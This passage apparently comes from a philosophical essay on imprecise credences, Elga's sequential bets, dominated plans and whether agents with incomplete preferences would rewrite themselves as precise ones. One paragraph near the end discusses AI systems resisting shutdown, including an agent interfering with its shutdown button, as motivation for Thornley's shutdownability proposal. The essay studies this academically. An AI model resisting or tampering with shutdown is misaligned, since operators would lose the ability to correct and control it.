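This view also answers the complaint that an agent with a sharp credence claims too much knowledge. An agent can have a credence of 0.5 in heads and still doubt that the coin's chance of heads is 0.5, because the credence describes the agent's state of mind, not the coin. In Carr's view, an agent with a middling credence in H is already withholding judgment about H and doesn't need to do anything more to withhold it.

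Carr has a separate reply for cases where the evidence doesn't settle which credence is right. Suppose you promise to pay someone £100 for wearing neon yellow trousers, and they arrive in a borderline shade. It may be indeterminate whether you owe the money, but that doesn't oblige you to pay in some indeterminate way. Similarly, it may be indeterminate which sharp credence an agent should have, but that doesn't require the agent to have an imprecise one.

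But Carr doesn't say which credence that is. Carr mentions a principle that would set it to the weighted average of the candidates, but only as a live possibility. Carr therefore defends having a sharp credence without giving an AI or its designers a way to calculate one.

### Where the weights come from

Levi objected that the members of a credal set cannot have probabilities, because they are permissible ways of judging and so are neither true nor false. Levi did accept that some hypotheses about probabilities are true or false. Hypotheses about the device's chance of success are a natural example, and an agent can sensibly give weights to the values 0.2 and 0.8. It is less clear what a weight means when the members are different ways of weighing the arguments about a pause in AI development. Carr would say that the weight is the agent's credence that the evidence supports that way of weighing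 them. This works if there is a fact about what the evidence supports, but Carr admits that it is debatable whether uncertainty is the right attitude to something indeterminate.

In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni considers two sources of weights. One is intuition, since most people could say which priors in their set seem more plausible. DiGiovanni replies that intuitions about the weights often conflict too. Even if someone would pick particular weights when forced to choose, it doesn't follow that they should believe the resulting average. Intuition may be slightly better than chance, but it can also be systematically wrong, as when people are overconfident about the stock market. If we can't tell which effect is larger in an unfamiliar domain, we have no clear reason to use the weights.

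One reader answered that we already rely on intuition when we prefer simpler theories, and that weighing considerations by feel is a weaker version of the same thing. DiGiovanni thinks the cases differ because we have only intuition to go on when choosing basic principles, whereas intuitions about what will happen in the far future deserve trust only if we have reason to think they track the facts. Another reader argued that some arbitrariness is unavoidable because no prior does well in every possible environment. DiGiovanni accepts this but thinks an agent should still avoid adding more arbitrariness.

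The other source is indifference, which gives every member equal weight. In the cube factory, indifference over side length gave 1/2 and indifference over face area gave 1/4. Weighting these two descriptions equally gives 3/8. Adding volume lowers the answer to about 0.29, and continuing to the tenth power of the side length lowers it to about 0.10. Because there are infinitely many powers, weight cannot be spread equally over all of them. The result therefore depends on which descriptions the agent happened to consider.

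An agent that is unsure of its weights could use a set of weightings. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) models this with credal sets over credal sets. Suppose the weight on the 0.8 model may be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. The credence in H then ranges from 0.38 to 0.62. If the agent is just as unsure how to weight those two extremes, the range narrows to about 0.45 to 0.55. Each repetition narrows the range further around 0.5, and the remaining imprecision soon becomes too small to affect most bets. But the narrowing stops at any level where the agent has no view at all about the weights.

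These objections are strong when there are no data to guide the weights, but they concern what an agent ought to believe. An AI that cared more about avoiding missed gains than about avoiding arbitrary beliefs could still pick some weights and act on the average.

### Keeping the weights without acting on the average

An agent can have exact weights and still treat uncertainty about the models as worse than ordinary risk. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, describe an agent that values an option f at

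V(f) = Σ w_i φ(EU_i(f)),

where EU_i(f) is the option's expected utility under model i and φ is an increasing function. The agent works out the expected utility under each model, applies φ to each result and then averages. If φ is a straight line, this reduces to maximising expected utility with the averaged prior. If φ is concave, meaning that it flattens as utility rises, a low value under one model hurts more than an equally high value under another helps.

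For example, take φ to be the natural logarithm. With equal weights, a ticket that pays $1 if the device succeeds has a value of

0.5 ln 0.2 + 0.5 ln 0.8 = ln 0.4.

The agent therefore values the ticket at exactly 40 cents, although the average probability of success is 0.5. The same reasoning explains the preference for red in Ellsberg's urn. The average chance of blue is one third, the same as the known chance of red, but uncertainty about the mixture makes a ticket on blue less attractive.

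Klibanoff and colleagues describe a manager who consults several experts and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a particular one is the best informed. The manager may trust that figure less than a 20 per cent chance in a lottery, and so act on it more cautiously. In their model, the weights represent what the agent believes, and φ represents how much it dislikes this kind of uncertainty. Maximin expected utility with the same priors is the extreme case in which the dislike is infinite.

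The models can be claims that someone could check, such as "this expert is the best informed". Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, study a special case in which the agent believes that data could reveal the true model. This partly answers Levi, because such models can be true or false.

A concave φ makes the agent sensitive to how it divides its uncertainty into models. Pearl notes that a detailed enough physical description of a coin toss would make the outcome certain. Suppose the agent treats "the toss will land heads" and "the toss will land tails" as two models, with probabilities of heads of 1 and 0. An averaging agent still values a $1 ticket on heads at 50 cents. If φ is the logarithm, the ticket is worthless to the agent, because its expected value under the tails model is 0 and ln 0 is minus infinity. Pearl suggests a convention for measuring confidence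 that would avoid this. It counts only possible causes of an event or of the evidence, described at an everyday level of detail. The convention seems sensible, but an averaging agent doesn't need one to place its bets.

The computer scientists Halpern and Leung propose a different way to use weights without averaging. For each model, their agent calculates how far each option falls short of the best one and multiplies the shortfall by the model's weight. It then picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. Given a choice between the $1 ticket and 40 cents in cash, the ticket falls 20 cents short under the 0.2 model, and the cash falls 40 cents short under the 0.8 model. With equal weights, the agent takes the ticket. After a failed trial, the weight on the 0.8 model drops to a quarter of the weight on the 0.2 model, and the agent takes the cash.

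### What an AI with weighted hypotheses would do

Suppose an AI owns a ticket that pays $1 if the device's next trial succeeds, and it values every dollar equally. The table shows the lowest cash offer it would accept for the ticket. The first two rows assume the AI starts with equal weights on the two models and updates them by Bayes' rule.

| How the AI decides | Before any trial | After one success | If it knows the chance is 0.5 |
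|---|---|---|---|
| Averages the models | $0.50 | $0.68 | $0.50 |
| Smooth model with φ = ln | $0.40 | $0.61 | $0.50 |
| Maximin expected utility, no weights | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0.50 |

An experimenter could also vary the stakes. Suppose an AI holds no tickets and has φ(x) = −e^(−10x)/10, which belongs to a family that Klibanoff and colleagues single out because its aversion to ambiguity is the same at every level of utility. The AI would pay at most 27 cents for a $1 ticket and sell one for no less than 73 cents. If the ticket paid one cent, both prices would be between 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the prize. A maximin agent's two prices would stay at 20 and 80 per cent of the prize at any stakes.

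The same φ would make the AI refuse Elga's bets A and B if it considered each alone. Each bet has an expected gain of $10 under one model and an expected loss of $5 under the other. An averaging AI would take both, since each is worth $2.50 to it. An agent with exact weights can therefore still miss gains if its φ is strongly curved.

An AI that followed DiGiovanni's view could average over models of the device if records of similar devices supported the weights, but it would not average over the ways of weighing the arguments about a pause in AI development. If those ways gave different answers on whether a bet on the pause was worth taking, maximality would allow the AI to accept or refuse. An AI that averaged everything would have an exact price for that bet too.

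## Whether avoiding sure losses in a sequence of choices requires a single prior

An agent that averages its credal set into one prior and maximises expected utility never refuses both of Elga's bets, which together guarantee $5. An agent that keeps the set may refuse both. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, identifies three requirements behind Elga's case against such agents. An agent that knows both bets are coming must not refuse both. It must treat bet B the same way whether it has just refused bet A or was never offered it, a condition called separability. And its decision rule must not make it always act as some sharp agent would, or its imprecision would make no difference. Elga holds that no rule meets all three requirements. Some critics reject one of them, while others look for a rule that meets them all.

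### Choosing among four plans

An agent that knows bet B is coming can compare whole plans before it decides about bet A.

| Plan | If H is true | If H is false | Best if the credence in H is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept both | $5 | $5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Accept A only | −$10 | $15 | 0.4 or less |
| Accept B only | $15 | −$10 | 0.6 or more |
| Refuse both | $0 | $0 | never best |

If an agent with credences from 0.1 to 0.8 applies maximality or E-admissibility to plans, it may pick any plan except refusing both bets, which leaves it $5 worse off than accepting both, whatever happens. Evan LaForge defended imprecise credences in this way in a July 2026 discussion of Elga's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. LaForge would turn down a bet at 2:1 odds on either side of a game between two unknown teams, but would take both bets on learning that both were available.

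However, Chandler points out in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that the agent never gets to choose directly between accepting both and refusing both. It decides about A first and B later. Suppose it plans to accept only B, so it refuses A. When B arrives, accepting it is optional too, so the agent may refuse it and end up with nothing.

LaForge answered that a rational agent doesn't change its mind without new information, and that an agent planning to accept only B would do so because it prefers B to nothing. This is true of a sharp agent, but an imprecise agent can pick that plan from several permitted ones without preferring B to nothing. It then has no such preference to act on when B is offered.

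The agent could keep its plan just because it made that plan, but this violates separability. Michael St Jules, another participant, asked why someone who had refused A couldn't care about completing a dominated sequence. Vasco Grilo, who started the discussion and favours sharp credences, found this very counterintuitive for an agent stipulated to care only about money. Grilo's reply fits Elga's example, but it doesn't show that an agent that values keeping its plans is making a mistake.

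### Accepting bet A as a precaution

St Jules also proposed a solution that requires no commitment. The agent should accept A, because it then can't end up refusing both bets, whatever it does later. Grilo objected that imprecise credences are supposed to leave A optional, and St Jules replied that they do so only when A is the only bet on offer.

Sud had already turned this idea into a decision rule. At each step, the agent considers only the choices still to come, so the rule respects separability. A sequence of these choices is admissible if it is best under at least one member of the credal set. The agent may choose an option only if it belongs to an admissible sequence. The agent must also avoid any option that could lead to an inadmissible sequence if some alternative is certain to lead to an admissible one. This last condition rules out refusing A. For a single bet, the rule is the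 same as E-admissibility.

Sud proves that the rule works for any finite series of choices between two bets on H, provided the agent knows the whole series in advance. Each choice has a break-even credence at which its two options are equally good, which is 0.6 for bet A and 0.4 for bet B. Every option the rule permits is best at the last break-even credence, in the order of the offers, that lies within the agent's range. The series as a whole is therefore best under one member of the set. When A comes before B, that credence is 0.4, and the agent must accept A but may accept or decline B. If B came before A, the agent would have to accept B instead. Some philosophers object to this dependence on order, but Sud does not.

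The precaution makes most sense for an agent that doesn't know what it will do about B. Sud grants that the rule may seem too strict for an agent that is certain it will accept B, since refusing A would then do no harm. The rule also lets an agent refuse A if a twin with the same beliefs and aims will decide about B on its behalf. An AI that hands later decisions to copies of itself would therefore need to know whether the copies count as the same agent.

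### Predicting the second choice

A maximin agent can usually predict its decision about B, and Elga has conceded that it accepts both bets when its credences run from 0 to 1. Chandler proves more generally that such an agent never refuses both bets if it knows its own credences, remembers its choices and is certain that it will choose rationally later. If its lower probability for H is above 0.4, it will accept B after refusing A. If its lower probability is 0.4 or less, refusing A has a worst expected value of at most zero and accepting A has one of at least $5, so it accepts A.

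Maximality and E-admissibility fail even under these favourable conditions. Suppose one member of the credal set assigns H probability 1, another assigns it probability 0, and both treat the agent as equally likely to accept or refuse B. Under the first, refusing A is worth $7.50 and accepting it −$2.50. Both rules therefore permit the agent to refuse A and then refuse B. Chandler questions whether Elga has given any reason to demand more than maximin provides.

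Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an imprecise agent can make reasonable sequences of decisions without them. They suggest that similar puzzles arise for agents with sharp credences but imprecise values, such as someone who can't compare two very different goods. If the puzzle rules out imprecise credences, it seems to rule out imprecise values too.

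When information can arrive between choices, maximin sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid it, as Elga notes. The two bets can be adapted to show this. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent is offered A or B. Accepting the bet without seeing the coin has an expected value of $2.50 at every credence in H. But if an agent with credences from 0.1 to 0.8 sees the coin before deciding, it refuses, because maximin rejects either bet on its own. It will therefore pay $1 not to see the coin, and then accept. It could have looked for free and accepted anyway, which would have left it $1 better off however the coin landed and whether or not H was true. The agent could have avoided this dominated plan by deciding at the start to accept and keeping to that decision.

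### Letting the agent change its mind

The philosopher Sarah Moss rejects the requirement that an agent never knowingly refuse a pair of bets like A and B. In Moss's view, an agent with an imprecise credence has to "identify" with one exact credence in its range whenever it acts, and it may identify with different ones at different times.

*Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (Lennertz 2022) retells Moss's main example. Your elderly mother must move in with you or with your sister in a distant city, and a psychologist will soon recommend which. You conclude that she will probably be happier with you. A friend then offers you 5,000 frequent flyer miles for five local bus tickets, and you refuse because your mother would use the tickets. By the next morning, with no new evidence, you think she would be happier with your sister. Another friend offers you six bus tickets for 5,000 miles, and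 you refuse because you will need the miles to visit. Accepting both trades would have gained you a bus ticket. Moss thinks you have simply changed your mind, and that this would be rational even if you had known both offers were coming.

Elga's bets come one right after the other, and Moss thinks people usually can't change the credence they identify with that quickly. Refusing both bets would therefore normally be irrational, but because of this psychological limit rather than because accepting both guarantees more money.

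Lennertz develops the idea by proposing that an agent identifies with a credence of 0.45 in H when it accepts that the probability of H is 0.45. To accept a claim, in the sense used by the philosophers Michael Bratman and L. Jonathan Cohen, is to take it for granted when deciding what to do, whether or not one believes it. For example, a builder might plan on the higher of two cost estimates. Moss's rule then becomes a special case of a general rule about acting on what one accepts.

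This plausibly explains how an agent can act on an exact number without believing it, but the protection it gives depends on how often the agent changes the number. An AI that recorded 0.45 at the start of a task and used it throughout would never refuse both bets during that task. One that picked a new number for each decision could refuse both, and Moss's appeal to human psychology would not apply to it.

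### Sequences that defeat looking ahead

Sud also shows that looking ahead doesn't always protect a permissive agent. In a case Sud credits to Seamus Bradley, one ticket pays $10 if H is true and another pays $10 if H is false. An agent whose credences in H range from 0.1 to 0.8 can't rank the two. It must add a $1 bonus to one ticket and then choose which to keep. Even with the bonus added, it may keep either ticket, so it may end up keeping the one without the bonus. Adding the bonus to the ticket it kept would have left it $1 better off for certain. This can happen whichever ticket gets the bonus, so the agent can't guard against it in advance.

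Sud's own example is a game show. A contestant opens one of doors 1, 2 and 3, then one of doors 4, 5 and 6, and the prizes depend on whether H is true. The table gives the total winnings in dollars, first if H is true and then if H is false.

| | Door 4 | Door 5 | Door 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 13 / 1 | 5 / 9 | 11 / 7 |
| Door 2 | 9 / 6 | 1 / 14 | 7 / 12 |
| Door 3 | 12 / 3 | 4 / 11 | 10 / 9 |

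Whether or not H is true, doors 1 and 5 together pay less than doors 2 and 6, doors 2 and 4 pay less than doors 1 and 6, and doors 3 and 5 pay less than doors 2 and 6. Under separability, the contestant judges doors 4, 5 and 6 on their own prizes, and each is best at some credence in the contestant's range. Every opening choice can therefore end in a dominated pair. Sud's contestant has credences from 0 to 1, but a range from 0.1 to 0.8 is enough for this result.

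A maximin contestant with the same range can predict that it will open door 6 whatever it does first, so it opens doors 3 and 6, which is not a dominated pair. A contestant that picks a good pair at the start and keeps to it also succeeds. Sud concludes that this puzzle, which has three options at each step instead of two, repairs Elga's argument for readers who already found it convincing.

A theorem by the economist Peter Hammond, which another participant raised in the forum discussion, suggests that no cleverer rule will remove the difficulty. Suppose an agent satisfies separability, and its behaviour depends only on the consequences of its available plans, not on how the choices are arranged in time. If both conditions hold in every finite sequence of choices, then, with some technical assumptions such as continuity, the agent must act as an expected utility maximiser with a single probability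 function. An imprecise agent therefore has to give up one of the conditions. Sud's rule and maximin keep separability, so their results depend on how the choices are arranged, while an agent that keeps its plans gives up separability.

### Whether an imprecise agent can predict itself

In *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, Mahtani (2016) raises a different objection to the maximin solution. Suppose someone has an imprecise credence that it will rain in London at midday on a distant New Year's Day. Offered a $1 ticket on rain for 45 cents, they might buy it on a whim, but with the same evidence and preferences they could as easily have refused. Mahtani thinks an imprecise credence is typically marked by this instability at every price between the lower and upper probabilities. If so, an agent with imprecise credences usually can't predict whether it will accept bet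 B. For someone who has refused A, accepting B is like buying a $1 ticket on H for 40 cents, which is well inside the unstable range.

Mahtani therefore asks for a decision rule that leaves betting unstable in ordinary cases but still makes it irrational to refuse both A and B. The midpoint rule fails because it makes betting stable, and permissive rules fail because they allow both refusals. Mahtani also rejects the proposal that acting narrows an agent's credences. Someone might buy tickets for 50 and 51 cents at ten o'clock, hear that the betting slips have blown away, and refuse both tickets at five past. If the purchase had narrowed their credences to 0.51 and above, refusing the 50-cent ticket would be irrational. Mahtani thinks two proposals may meet both conditions. One requires agents to keep certain plans, and the other requires them to judge certain sequences as a whole. An imprecise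 agent that adopts either must answer Elga's argument for separability.

Mahtani argues that sharp credences have a problem too. If they guarantee stable betting, then almost everyone is irrational in the everyday sense, since almost everyone's betting is unstable. If they don't guarantee it, they don't explain why a sensible person would never refuse both bets.

Mahtani's argument is persuasive about people but weaker for artificial agents. A program that follows maximin can know that it does, and it can bet stably without sharp credences. For example, if its credences in H range from 0.1 to 0.8, it will decline both to buy and to sell a ticket that pays $1 if H at every price between 10 and 80 cents. An expected utility maximiser with a sharp credence could decline both at only one price. Sud's rule doesn't require the agent to predict its choice about B, because it recommends accepting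 A exactly when that choice is open. The rule therefore works for Elga's two bets even if Mahtani is right about instability, though it still fails once the ticket bonus is added.

### The complete class theorem

Abraham Wald's complete class theorem describes what an agent's behaviour looks like when it does avoid dominated plans. Suppose there are finitely many possible states of the world, and let u_s(x) be the expected utility of plan x in state s. A plan is dominated in Wald's sense if another available plan is at least as good in every state and better in some. If the agent can randomise between plans, then for every undominated plan x there are probabilities p_s, adding up to 1, such that

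Σ p_s u_s(x) ≥ Σ p_s u_s(y)

for every available plan y. In other words, x is best for some prior. In the other direction, any plan that is best for a prior that gives every state a positive probability is undominated.

The proof represents each plan as a point whose coordinates are its payoffs in the different states. Randomising fills in the space between the points, so the set of achievable payoffs is convex. An undominated plan lies on the outer edge of this set, and a flat surface can touch the set there without cutting into it. The surface's slope gives the probabilities. For Elga's bets, "accept A only" is at (−10, 15), "accept both" is at (5, 5) and "accept B only" is at (15, −10). The line from "accept A only" to "accept both" corresponds to a credence of 0.4 in H, and the line from there to "accept B only" corresponds to 0.6.

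The theorem fails without randomisation, because a plan can then be undominated without being best for any prior. For example, an agent might be offered $4 in cash, a ticket that pays $10 if H is true, or a ticket that pays $10 if H is false. No credence in H makes the cash the best choice, but it is dominated only if the agent can randomise between the tickets. With infinitely many states, the theorem needs further technical conditions, and some undominated plans may only be limits of plans that are best for some prior.

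Wald's definition of domination also averages payoffs over known chances. The agent that sees a coin choose between A and B and refuses whichever bet comes up gets nothing, while always accepting is worth $2.50 on average whether H is true or false. Refusing is therefore dominated in Wald's sense, but not if we count the coin's result as part of the state, because accepting then loses $10 in some states.

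A plan can include responses to evidence, and the theorem then applies to the whole plan. If an agent foresees every situation it might face, chooses one undominated plan for its entire existence and never departs from it, then under the theorem's conditions everything it does will fit one prior updated by Bayes' rule. This is the theorem's strongest support for the claim that capable agents will behave as though their credences were sharp.

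### From acting as if to having

An agent's plan can fit a prior that the agent doesn't hold. Accepting both of Elga's bets, for example, is consistent with a credence of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6. The theorem shows that at least one prior fits the plan, but not that the agent used that prior to choose.

The prior that fits an agent's choices can also change from one problem to the next. A maximin agent with credences from 0.1 to 0.8 accepts both bets when it knows both are coming, which fits a credence between 0.4 and 0.6. It refuses A when offered A alone, which requires a credence of at least 0.6, and refuses B when offered B alone, which requires a credence of at most 0.4. No single prior fits all three choices. The theorem gives one prior for all of them only if the agent treats these situations as parts of one larger problem and plans for them together.

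An agent that chooses plans by E-admissibility always acts on a plan that is best under some member of its set, and doing so doesn't remove any members from the set. Suppose it plans to accept only A, and does so. Its behaviour so far fits a credence of 0.4 or less. Someone then unexpectedly offers it, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if H is true. A sharp agent with a credence of 0.4 must refuse. The imprecise agent may buy the ticket, because its set still includes members that give H a credence above 0.5. If evidence about H arrives, the agent updates all the members, not just those that fit its plan.

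This distinction can matter even if belief is tied as closely to behaviour as some philosophers think, because behaviour includes what an agent would do in other circumstances. *The Dispositional Account of Credence*, for example, holds that an agent's dispositions to choose determine its credal state, which the paper models as a set of sets of credence functions. An agent disposed to pick any of three plans then has a different credal state from one disposed to pick only "accept both", even if each agent in fact accepts both bets.

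An imprecise agent can avoid every dominated plan it can foresee by choosing an undominated plan at the start and keeping to it. It doesn't need a single prior to do this, though an outside observer could find one that fits its choices. If it instead judges each choice afresh, some foreseeable sequences will lead it into a dominated plan, whether it follows maximin or a more permissive rule.

A single prior still has an advantage when offers arrive without warning. Suppose A is offered today and B next year, with no hint of B beforehand and no new evidence about H. An agent with a constant credence of 0.45 accepts both bets without planning ahead or remembering anything. An imprecise agent may refuse both and miss $5. Sud and LaForge don't think this would be irrational, because the agent didn't know what was coming. The imprecise agent could avoid some of these losses by remembering what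 it has refused and letting that restrict its later choices, but it would again have to give up separability.

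## Whether an imprecise agent would rewrite itself as a precise one

An agent that can edit its own code or design its successor has more ways to stop missing sure gains than one that can only choose among bets. It could bind itself to a plan or replace its credal set with a single prior. It would judge these changes by its present beliefs and decision rule. Demski says in *Understanding Trust* that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them. The best-known argument that imprecise credences would not tile is about incomplete preferences in general. Imprecise credences produce such preferences under rules such as maximality.

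### A contract about pizza

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI researcher John Wentworth argued that a system, such as a market of traders, can be safe from exploitation without having a utility function. He proposed viewing any such system as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto over every trade. Soares later persuaded him that the committee would not stay as it was. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) explains why with an example in which two subagents, John and David, have to share a pizza. Their utilities are as follows.

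| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

John and David start with a cheese pizza. Three times, someone offers to replace their current pizza with one that has a randomly chosen topping, and they accept only if both prefer it. Bewley's agent follows the same kind of rule, keeping its status quo unless every probability function favours a change. John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John would veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David would veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

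Before any offers arrive, John and David can sign a contract. John agrees to let anchovy replace mushroom, and David agrees to let pepperoni replace anchovy. Their joint preferences then rank all five toppings, with sausage best, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

This deal could hurt one party if one kind of swap came up much more often than the other. Wentworth and Lorell therefore add a random draw at signing that decides whether each party gives up the veto. They set the probabilities so that the expected amount of anchovy stays the same.

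Suppose each offer is equally likely to be any of the four toppings other than cheese, which makes 64 equally likely sequences of three offers. With both vetoes in force, 4 sequences end in mushroom, 14 in pepperoni, 9 in anchovy and 37 in sausage. If John always gives up the veto and David does so with probability 2/3, then on average 1 sequence ends in mushroom and 17 in pepperoni, while the other numbers stay the same. Expected utility rises from about 3.23 to 3.28 for both John and David.

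The trick works whenever a system prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. Wentworth and Lorell call such preferences strongly incomplete. Imprecise credences can produce this pattern too, as when an agent prefers the bet on H with a $1 bonus to the bet alone, but has no preference between declining and either one. If no three outcomes fit the pattern, the outcomes can be sorted into ranked groups with no preferences within each group, and numbering the groups in order gives a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, because a system that has them gains by committing itself to more complete ones.

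Wentworth and Lorell present this as a sketch and point out several gaps. One is that John and David ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell reply that this fits a short-sighted system whose preferences were shaped in advance by a designer, evolution or a training process. If John and David also looked ahead while trading, the value of a mushroom pizza would change as time ran out or as they learned more about the coming offers. The contract would then have to be a policy for responding to events, because no fixed ranking of toppings would work.

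### When the members disagree about future offers

The contract also depends on John and David having the same beliefs about which offers are coming. This assumption matters most for imprecise credences, because the members of a credal set may assign different probabilities to future offers.

Suppose a fair coin decides which of Elga's two bets, A or B, the agent is offered. If its credences in H range from 0.1 to 0.8, and it accepts only bets that every credence in that range favours, it will refuse either one. But a policy of accepting whichever bet is offered has an expected value of $2.50 under every credence in the range, so the agent, like John and David, gains by committing to that policy in advance.

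Now suppose the agent's credence that the offer will be A is also imprecise, running from 0.1 to 0.9, and that every member treats the offer as independent of H. One member gives H a probability of 0.8 and A a probability of 0.9. Under this member, bet A is worth −$5 and bet B is worth $10, so the policy is worth

0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 10 = −$3.50.

Another member gives both a probability of 0.1, which makes the policy worth −$5.50. Randomising doesn't help. If the agent accepts A with probability a and B with probability b, it avoids an expected loss under both members only if b is at least 4.5 times a and a is at least 5.4 times b. Both conditions hold only when a and b are zero, so the agent makes no commitment. If its credence in A ran only from 0.4 to 0.6, accepting whichever bet arrived would be worth at least 50 cents under every member.

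Wentworth and Lorell suggest that subagents with different beliefs might use bets or insurance to make the contract work. Two people with separate interests could do this, but a single agent uses all the probability functions in its credal set to evaluate the same bank balance, so no payment can pass between them.

### Looking ahead instead of filling the gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that Wentworth and Lorell consider only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, a veto rule that ignores what comes next. Thornley's alternative, the Caprice Rule, compares whole sequences of trades. It forbids a sequence if another available one is at least as good according to all of the agent's utility functions and better according to at least one. The agent may choose freely among the remaining sequences. An agent that knows it can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for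 pepperoni will not keep the mushroom.

Thornley infers that missed gains put little pressure on the agent to change itself. An agent that foresees the pepperoni can get it without completing its preferences, while one that doesn't foresee it won't know that it has missed anything. The pressure has to come from a far-sighted designer of a short-sighted agent, and completing the agent's preferences may not help the designer either. Suppose the agent has no preference between A and B. In half of all cases, choosing B would lead to an offer of A+, an improved A. In the other half, choosing A would lead to an offer of B+. An agent that chooses A with probability p misses an improvement with probability

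0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5.

Giving the agent a fixed preference for A or B leaves this figure unchanged. If the A+ cases made up 60 per cent of the total, a fixed preference for B would cut the figure to 0.4, but teaching the agent to look ahead would cut it to zero.

Wentworth answered that agents rarely know which trades are coming. When John and David have mushroom and someone offers them anchovy, they can't tell whether an offer of pepperoni will follow. Thornley replied that the agent can treat the swap as a lottery. If it gives a later pepperoni offer a probability of 1/2 and would accept it, taking anchovy now gives it an even chance of ending up with anchovy or pepperoni.

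This is a good reply when the agent has probabilities for future offers. In the 64-sequence example, giving up both vetoes without any random draw raises David's expected utility from 207/64 to 208/64 and John's from 207/64 to 214/64, so a Caprice Rule agent that compares whole policies cannot keep both vetoes. But if the agent has imprecise credences about the offers, there may be no policy that is better under every member, and the agent may then keep the vetoes.

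Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, formalizes this approach in a set of theorems. He starts from Strong Maximality, a rule Richard Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. An agent that follows it discards every option that is worse than some alternative, and then any option it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. Petersen's version, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies this rule to plans and adds a tie-breaker, under which the agent must avoid any currently acceptable plan that was worse than a plan available earlier.

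An ice cream example from Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, shows what the tie-breaker does. Someone prefers mint with chocolate chips to plain mint but has no preference between pistachio and either. They might swap mint with chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, and end up with a worse version of what they had. Petersen's rule allows the first swap but forbids the second, because plain mint is worse than the mint with chips they could have kept. The rule therefore gives up separability.

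Petersen proves that when outcomes are certain, an agent following Strong Maximality can't be forced into a sure loss, even if it never looks ahead, provided no cycle in its preferences includes a strict preference. An agent that plans with the dynamic rule also avoids choosing a sure loss or missing a sure gain when its preferences permit but don't require doing so. This holds under uncertainty even if the agent reconsiders its plan at every step, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. If the agent reasons backward from its last choice, the result holds without that condition.

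All these proofs assume precise beliefs. Petersen builds on a theorem that represents an agent by a set of pairs, each containing a probability function and a measure of value. But Petersen uses the same probability function in every pair, so the incompleteness comes entirely from what the agent values.

One result extends easily to imprecise credences. Suppose two plans differ only in what the agent does after learning that some event has occurred, and one plan is better under every member of the credal set. If every member gave the event a positive probability, that plan is still better under every member after updating on the event. The other results may not carry over as easily, especially for agents that follow maximin.

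### Whether the gaps close anyway

An agent's choices might gradually complete its preferences even if it never sets out to complete them. Petersen calls this trammelling, and argues that it doesn't happen when the agent knows which choices it may face, or at least has probabilities for them. Suppose a mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it walks toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it had no preference for hay when it set off. Similarly, an agent that picks one of several acceptable plans and carries it out has not acquired a preference for that plan.

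Choices the agent had never considered are more difficult. Petersen proves that if they bring no new outcomes, the agent can still choose arbitrarily among the outcomes that were acceptable at the start. New outcomes can close some gaps, but Petersen proves a limit on how many. Suppose outcomes fall into classes, and two outcomes are comparable exactly when they belong to the same class. The agent can then always choose freely among at least as many outcomes as there are classes, because the best outcome in each class remains acceptable.

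This limit doesn't apply to most gaps that come from imprecise credences. An agent with credences in H from 0.1 to 0.8 can compare bet A with $13 in cash, since A is worth at most $12.50 at any of those credences. It can also compare $13 with nothing. But it can't compare A with nothing, so its outcomes don't fall into separate classes. Thornley calls gaps that a large enough improvement can close "local", and those that no improvement can close "global". Petersen has a more general result that requires only transitive preferences. Under this result, the agent can still choose freely among options that it can't compare with one another and that are not worse than any other outcome, but the result doesn't guarantee that many such options will remain.

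Wentworth responds that Petersen has moved the completion of the agent's preferences to the start. The agent somehow picks one acceptable plan, and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. Petersen replies that the agent might pick differently if it faced the same choice again. If it chose B from a menu of A, A+ and B, an observer who inferred that it prefers B to A+ could mispredict its next choice.

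Each of them is right about a different kind of evidence. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent that knows both of Elga's bets are coming and picks arbitrarily among the undominated plans. Some copies accept only A, some only B and some both. Any one copy's choices fit a sharp credence in H, but no single sharp credence fits the choices of all the copies, because none makes accepting only A and accepting only B both the best plan.

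The dispute matters for a proposal to keep AI systems from resisting shutdown. An agent with complete preferences will rarely be exactly indifferent about when its operators shut it down, so it may give something up to delay or hasten shutdown. Thornley proposes training agents to lack preferences between courses of events that end in shutdown at different times. If such agents tended to complete their preferences, they could regain a motive to resist. Thornley answers that they have no reason to complete them if they can make a plan and stick to it. Wentworth worries that an arbitrarily chosen plan could include interfering with the shutdown button. Petersen agrees that lacking these preferences is not enough to prevent this, and points to the further conditions in Thornley's proposal, which rule out giving something up to change the probability of shutdown.

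### A maximin agent that abandons its plan

The incompleteness discussed so far could have come from values alone. A separate problem concerns beliefs, and it affects agents whose preferences are complete. Suppose someone draws a ball from Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow. If the ball is yellow, the agent wins $1. Otherwise, the agent learns only that the ball isn't yellow, bets on red or blue, and wins $1 if the bet is right.

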